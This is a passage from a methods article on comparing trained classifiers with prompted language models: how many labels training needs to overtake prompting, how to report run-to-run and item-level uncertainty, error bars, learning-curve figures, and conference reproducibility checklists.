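|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support, French | 0.620 | 0.756 | 0.870 | 0.876 | | |
| General, English | 0.855 | 0.634 | 0.888 | 0.919 | 0.961 | 0.543 |
| Financial, English | 0.554 | 0.288 | 0.676 | 0.732 | 0.855 | 0.576 |
| Medical, English | 0.464 | 0.358 | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.477 | 0.702 |

Uppala puts the crossover with the filter at about 100 labels for customer support in French, German and Spanish, 500 for general English text and 1,000 for medical text. Because only four training sizes were tested, the crossovers could be anywhere up to 100, between 100 and 500, and between 500 and 1,000 labels, respectively. The medical estimate is also sensitive to small score differences. The fine-tuned model gains only 0.004 between 1,000 labels and all 3,592, so it would not have matched the filter even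 with all the labels if the filter had scored 0.014 higher.

When GPT-4o replaces the filter as the comparison, the fine-tuned model wins on general English text with only 100 labels. On medical text, it is still more than 20 points behind with all 3,592. The fine-tuned model trained for three epochs at every size, which is only about 20 updates with 100 labels, so it may have been undertrained there. That would raise the number of labels it needed to catch up. Uppala's description also suggests that the fine-tuned model got credit for finding part of a name or address, while the filter got credit only for exact matches. That would lower the number of labels the model needed to match the filter.

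The number of labels needed depends just as much on the trained predictor. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* measured how many labels three predictors need to overtake Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each option. The predictors were a logistic regression on word counts, a fine-tuned DeBERTa (a relative of BERT), and Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned with a memory-saving form of LoRA.

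| Task (number of classes) | Jev's macro-F1 | Logistic regression | DeBERTa | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (3) | 0.514 | 500 to 1,000 | 100 to 250 | at most 100 |
| Financial sentiment (3) | 0.752 | not reached | 250 to 500 | at most 100 |
| Question type (6) | 0.922 | not reached | 1,000 to 2,500 | 500 to 2,500 |
| Home-assistant requests (64) | 0.908 | not reached | 2,500 to 5,000 | 500 to 2,500 |
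| General assistant requests (150) | 0.978 | not reached | not reached | 500 to 2,500 |

The upper end of each range is the smallest training size at which a 95% bootstrap interval over seeds and test items puts the trained predictor ahead. The lower end is the next smaller size tested. These ranges are therefore not confidence intervals for n*, which may lie well below them. On question types, Qwen's average score passed Jev's at around 150 labels, but its lead was not clear until 2,500.

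The study chose settings on a full development set, whose labels do not count towards n. In a rerun that drew the validation labels from each budget instead, every range for DeBERTa and the logistic regression stayed the same, but Qwen no longer overtook Jev on the 150 classes.

For rare outcomes, the number of positive examples can be a more useful count than the number of rows. *EventGPT* (2026) compares a model pretrained on bank customers' histories, which needs no labels for a new target, with a trained gradient-boosting model. For the most common of five kinds of event, the gradient-boosting model needed between 10,000 and 30,000 labelled rows to match the pretrained model. For the hardest, 300,000 rows were not enough. The number of positive examples needed varied much less, from about 50 to 400 across the five events, so it is probably the better guide to a new task. However, a team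 that has to label rows at random to find the positives still pays for every row.

### Crossovers outside the sweep

When e is at or below the fitted floor c, the formula has no solution. When e is slightly above c, the solution can be very large. On the invented curve, an error of 0.105 gives n* = 25,600, and raising c by half a percentage point makes n* infinite. A sweep that ends at 1,600 labels can't distinguish these cases, so the team should report "more than 1,600" and omit the extrapolated number, or at least label it as an extrapolation. If the trained predictor is already ahead at the smallest size, 25 labels, the team should report "at most 25".

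Results without a crossover still belong in any summary over several tasks. Ding keeps the ten pairings without one in the denominator, so training wins in 86% of pairings rather than all of them. A median can include values known only as "more than 1,600" if they make up fewer than half of the values, but a mean can't.

A trained predictor's average score can also pass the prompted model's without a clear lead. With 150 classes, DeBERTa's average score passed Jev's at around 12,400 labels. At the full 14,939, its lead was 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.8, so the study reports the crossover as not reached. A result of "never" applies only to the predictor tested. Logistic regression did not clearly overtake Jev on four of the five tasks, even with every label available, but the fine-tuned Qwen clearly overtook it on all five with at most 2,500 labels.

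### Frontier models in 2026

ChatGPT-4 and GPT-4.1 mini are far behind the best models of late 2026, so n* values measured against them are probably too low for a team choosing today. Published comparisons with newer models mostly use a single training size.

Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *VRLLM*, tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon on finding an extremely rare class in Visa's card transactions. At the false-positive rate Visa allows, the three models, given no examples, found 0% of the positive cases. A one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on billions of rows found 38.3%, and LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, found 8.1%.

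The zero is not very informative, because tied scores could produce it. If a model gives the same top probability to many ordinary transactions, a strict limit on false positives excludes them all, along with any positives that share that probability. On this metric, a classifier that finds a single case beats the frontier models, so n* could be very small. Dou and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on one threshold, and newer generations generally did better on it. A sweep scored by that area could give a very different n*.

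Prompted models are much stronger on short texts. Weisser and Lukassen (2026), in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, asked models including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol whether a customer's message showed an intention to leave, and the best language model reached an F1 of about 0.95. They also trained two classifiers on the same 317-row corpus, but only at one training size. The corpus and its labels have been public for years, so contamination is possible here too. Weisser and Lukassen cite earlier work in which fine-tuned models needed about 100 labels on average to match prompted ones, and thousands on some two-class tasks.

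Wide numeric tables may be an exception to the trend. Garnelo and Czarnecki put all the training rows into Claude Opus 4.6's prompt, and on average it closed only 42% of the gap between always guessing the most common class and using the best classical method. Its accuracy fell as they added columns, while the classical methods held steady or improved.

In other cases, n* will become larger and harder to measure as prompted models improve, because their errors approach the floor of the learning curve. In the last row of the invented example, where e is two points above the floor, estimating n* to within about 20% requires a standard error of 0.2 points on the prompted model's error. Without pairing, that would take about 26,000 test items.

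## Reporting the results

A complete report of a comparison fits in one table, one figure and two released files. The table below reports the invented comparison from earlier, on 500 test items, and adds five training runs on 250 labels. It assumes the team used 200 labels to choose the prompt.

### A model table

| Method | Labels (n) | Runs (R) | What differed between runs | Test items (M) | Mean | SD over runs | Gap to prompted model (95% interval) |
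|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1,000 | 5 | Training draw, initialisation | 500 | 83.2 | 1.9 | +2.6 (−1.5 to 6.7) |
| Classifier | 250 | 5 | Training draw, initialisation | 500 | 77.6 | 3.1 | −3.0 (−7.9 to 1.9) |
| Prompted model | 200, to choose the prompt | 5 | Repeated calls, same prompt | 500 | 80.6 | 0.3 | |

*Invented data. Scores are percentages of the available marks on the same 500 items. SDs are sample SDs (divisor R − 1). Intervals cover variation between runs and between items, but not between prompts.*

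Readers need the fourth column to interpret the SDs in the seventh. Each training run used new data, while the prompted runs only repeated the same calls, so the SDs of 1.9 and 0.3 don't show that prompting is far more stable than training. The last column gives the interval for the gap, which readers can't calculate from the means and SDs alone.

### What "±" means

The five runs on 1,000 labels could appear in a paper as 83.2 ± 1.9 (the SD), 83.2 ± 0.9 (the SE) or 83.2 ± 2.4 (a 95% interval for the mean over runs). Some papers use "±" for half the range, which here is 2.5. A reader who mistakes the SE for an SD will underestimate the spread of the runs by more than half.

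Even "SD" is ambiguous, because by default the Python library pandas divides the sum of squares by R − 1 and NumPy divides it by R. The same five scores have an SD of 1.92 in pandas and 1.72 in NumPy. With three runs, dividing by R makes the SD 18% smaller. The caption should therefore state the divisor.

In *SHERPA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how to report different kinds of uncertainty side by side. They trained a language model to tutor simulated students and measured how often the students then solved 528 mathematics problems. Runs with three training seeds scored 69.0%, 66.8% and about 70.8%. The paper gives a 95% interval from resampling the problems next to each score and the summary 68.9 ± 2.0 below them, defining "±" as the sample SD across training seeds.

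The intervals for the second and third seeds, 64.5 to 69.1 and 68.5 to 73.1, barely overlap, although both runs were tested on the same problems. An interval computed over problems leaves out the variation between training runs. Xu and colleagues' main table uses only the first seed, with an interval of 66.8 to 71.2. Including variation across both seeds and problems, as in the earlier calculations, gives an interval of roughly 65 to 73, about 1.7 times as wide. Their main conclusion still holds, since the untrained tutor scored 48.6%, well below this range. They repeated only their own training, so the rival trained tutor's variation across seeds is unknown.

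### Releasing the runs and the predictions

Per-run scores let readers see whether one run accounts for most of the SD. For students who wanted to compare two approaches, Xu and colleagues report a mean of 63.2% and an SD of 5.6 points. Two seeds scored near 60% and the third near 70%, so the SD mostly reflects one unusually good run.

Per-item predictions are even more useful. A file with one row for each item, method and run lets a reader calculate the paired interval for any gap, account for grouped items, switch to another metric or correct a wrong label. It also lets anyone compare a new model with the old ones without retraining them. For the invented table, the file has 7,500 rows, small enough to attach to any paper. Item numbers and predictions are enough for most of these uses if the licence forbids sharing the test texts.

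### The learning-curve figure

The figure for a training-size sweep should have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so that every doubling takes up the same width. On a linear axis from 25 to 1,600 labels, the sizes up to 200 would share the first 11% of the plot, where the crossover often falls. Each run should appear as a dot, with a line through the means and a band around the line. The caption has to define the band, for example as a 95% interval for the mean over runs. The dots are needed as well as the band because a single failed run appears as a dot far below the rest but only widens the band.

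The prompted model's score needs an uncertainty band as well. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) adapted small open models to rate chatbot replies as human annotators would, and compared them with two GPT models. They drew the GPT models as bare horizontal lines, which makes those scores look exact. The adapted models' scores in the same figure come from one seed, and from whichever of two starting points did better on the test set. Janusko and colleagues disclose this and also report SDs across seeds, which reach 0.09 for the least stable model on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Others could copy the caption of another of their figures, which defines the error bars as 95% confidence intervals across ten initialisation seeds.

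A band also shows how uncertain the crossover is. In the earlier invented sweep, the prompted model's error of 18% met the classifier's curve at 100 labels. If that error varies between prompt wordings with an SD of 2.2 points, a band of one SD either side meets the curve from about 60 to 190 labels.

Both bands should show only run-to-run variation, because a harder set of test items would shift both the trained predictor's curve and the prompted model's score. A second panel below can plot the gap between them at each training size, with a line at zero and an interval that accounts for variation across both runs and test items. If the curves do not cross within the sweep, the caption should give the bound on the training size at which they would cross.

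### Wording that matches the evidence

Each of the three kinds of claim from the first section needs its own wording. The first row below uses the earlier example of 1,000 reviews, and the other rows use the table above.

| Claim about | Too strong | Supported by the data |
|---|---|---|
| One fitted model and one prompt | "Our classifier significantly outperforms language models." | "The classifier we are releasing, trained once on 500 labels, beat our prompt by 3.0 points on 1,000 reviews (95% interval over reviews: 0.6 to 5.4)." |
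| Two methods on these items | "Training beats prompting (83.2 vs 80.6)." | "On these 500 items, classifiers trained on 1,000 labels beat our prompt by 2.6 points on average (95% interval over five runs of each: 0.2 to 5.0)." |
| Two methods on the task | "Trained classifiers are better at this task." | "With 1,000 labels the classifier scored 2.6 points higher, but the interval for new runs and new items (−1.5 to 6.7) includes zero, so either method may be better." |

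The supported sentences are longer mainly because they include the training size and what the interval covers. They also refer to "our prompt" instead of "language models" because the team tested one prompt on one model. Describing results as "comparable" implies equivalence, so the equivalence margin should be reported too.

### Bold type, averages and missing results

Many papers print the highest score in each column in bold, however small the lead. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, fine-tuned language models on synthetic inputs that people can't read, and compared the results with fine-tuning on ordinary text. Their main table has one run per setting, with the winners in bold. They then repeated six of the settings three times each, and in three of the six the winner changed:

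| Model and test | Ordinary text, one run | Synthetic, one run | Ordinary text, three runs | Synthetic, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.93 | 94.16 | 93.93 ± 0.21 | 93.78 ± 0.33 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU (knowledge) | 80.89 | 80.81 | 80.89 ± 0.17 | 81.15 ± 0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B, MBPP (programming) | 66.8 | 67.2 | 66.8 ± 0.4 | 66.6 ± 0.6 |

On MBPP, the single-run lead of 0.4 points is a difference of two tasks out of 500. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that three runs are too few to establish significance. Their evidence that their method beats a rival method of generating synthetic data is much stronger, because theirs scored higher in 35 of 36 combinations of model and test at the largest data budget.

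The means for ordinary text also match the single-run scores to the last digit in all six repeated settings. Three new runs would rarely produce such a match, so the earlier scores may have been carried over. Per-run scores would show whether they were. The simplest way to handle bold type is to drop it and let readers look at the intervals for the gaps. A team that keeps bold type should use it for every method whose gap to the best one has an interval that includes zero, and explain the rule in the caption.

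An average over datasets can hide a reversal in which method scores higher. Xu and colleagues trained one tutor only with students who accept any teaching style. Averaged over seven kinds of student, it scored 52.0%, against 48.6% for the untrained tutor. But with students who wanted to watch one step at a time, it scored 40.6% against 47.8%, so anyone teaching such students would choose the wrong tutor from the average alone. The reversal might be partly due to chance, since the main tutor's score with these students had an SD of 4.0 points across seeds. Xu and colleagues report the score for every kind of student, so readers can judge the reversal for themselves.

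Dropping failed runs can change which method wins. Suppose a sixth run of the invented classifier, on 1,000 labels, fails to learn and scores 61.0. The mean over six runs is 79.5, which puts the classifier 1.1 points behind the prompted model. Without that run, the classifier leads by 2.6 points. If a run crashes because a machine broke, the team can rerun it, since the failure has nothing to do with the method. A run that finishes with a poor model is a result, and the team can discard it only under a rule that it wrote beforehand and that doesn't use the test labels, such as retraining whenever validation accuracy is no better than chance. That rule is then part of the method, and the paper should report how often the team applied it.

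Unreadable answers from the prompted model raise the same problem. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested language models that decide whether an AI agent has followed a safety policy. Their program couldn't parse some of one model's answers, which cut its items from 300 to 245, and they report both numbers. They had given this model more items than the other replication models to make up for the failures. The extra items restore the sample size, but the score still leaves out the items that failed. If those items were counted first as all wrong and then as all right, as Bozzolan and colleagues do for timeouts, a score of 80% on the 245 items would become a range of 65% to 84% on all 300.

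Weng and colleagues also propose a "Judge Card", a short standard disclosure that includes the parsing rule, the number of reruns, the model version and the test date. Any paper that uses a prompted model could include the same four facts.

### What conferences ask

NeurIPS has the most detailed requirements, and it rejects papers before review if they lack a completed checklist (NeurIPS, 2026). For error bars, authors should state which sources of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show the SD or the SE. They should avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as 99% ± 2. They should also state whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more computation than the reported experiments. Authors may answer "no" to the question on error bars if they give a reason, and NeurIPS gives the amount of computation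 required as an example.

Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, does not welcome this level of detail. He traces the requirement to a single line in 2021 that asked whether authors had reported error bars. He thinks that question was reasonable, because many methods depend on random choices, but criticises the "statistics creep" that followed. When the gap is a few points, though, readers need answers to the questions added since, and most of those take one sentence in a caption.

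ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language processing, asks whether each result is a single run, a maximum or a mean. It also asks authors to report hyperparameter searches that they stopped early. It suggests repeated runs with different seeds or Clopper-Pearson intervals as examples of error bars. Repeated runs measure run-to-run variation, while Clopper-Pearson intervals measure test-item variation, so two papers can both follow the guidance and report error bars that mean different things.

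The AAAI 2023 *Reproducibility Checklist* asked for the number of runs behind each result, and IJCAI's 2026 guidelines include the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter. For a prompted model, the equivalent is the number of prompts tried. Neither NeurIPS nor ACL Rolling Review mentions prompt wording as a source of variation or asks for an interval on the gap between systems. A paper can therefore meet their requirements and still omit the uncertainty that matters most in these comparisons.

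There is little evidence on compliance. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined the answers from EMNLP 2025, the first conference for which ACL Rolling Review published authors' completed checklists with their papers. Of the justifications for answering "no", 44.9% were brief or empty. This figure covers all the questions together, so we can't tell from it how many papers lack error bars. It suggests that many authors treat the checklist as a formality, so readers should check the papers for error bars.

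### A checklist for the comparison

1. Name the exact model version, and give the dates of the calls, the temperature and the full prompt.
2. Give n for every method, including labels used for validation or for choosing a prompt.
3. Give R, and list what differed between runs.
4. Give M, and state whether the items come in groups.
5. Report each method's mean and SD over runs.
6. Report each gap with its interval, and state which variation the interval covers.
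7. Define every "±", band and error bar in the caption, including the SD's divisor.
8. Report how many settings, prompts and seeds the team tried, and which data it used to choose among them.
9. Count the failed runs, refusals and unreadable answers, and explain how they affect the scores.
10. Print the result for each dataset next to any average.
11. Plot every run of the sweep on a logarithmic axis, with the prompted model as a band.
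12. Release the per-run scores and the per-item predictions.
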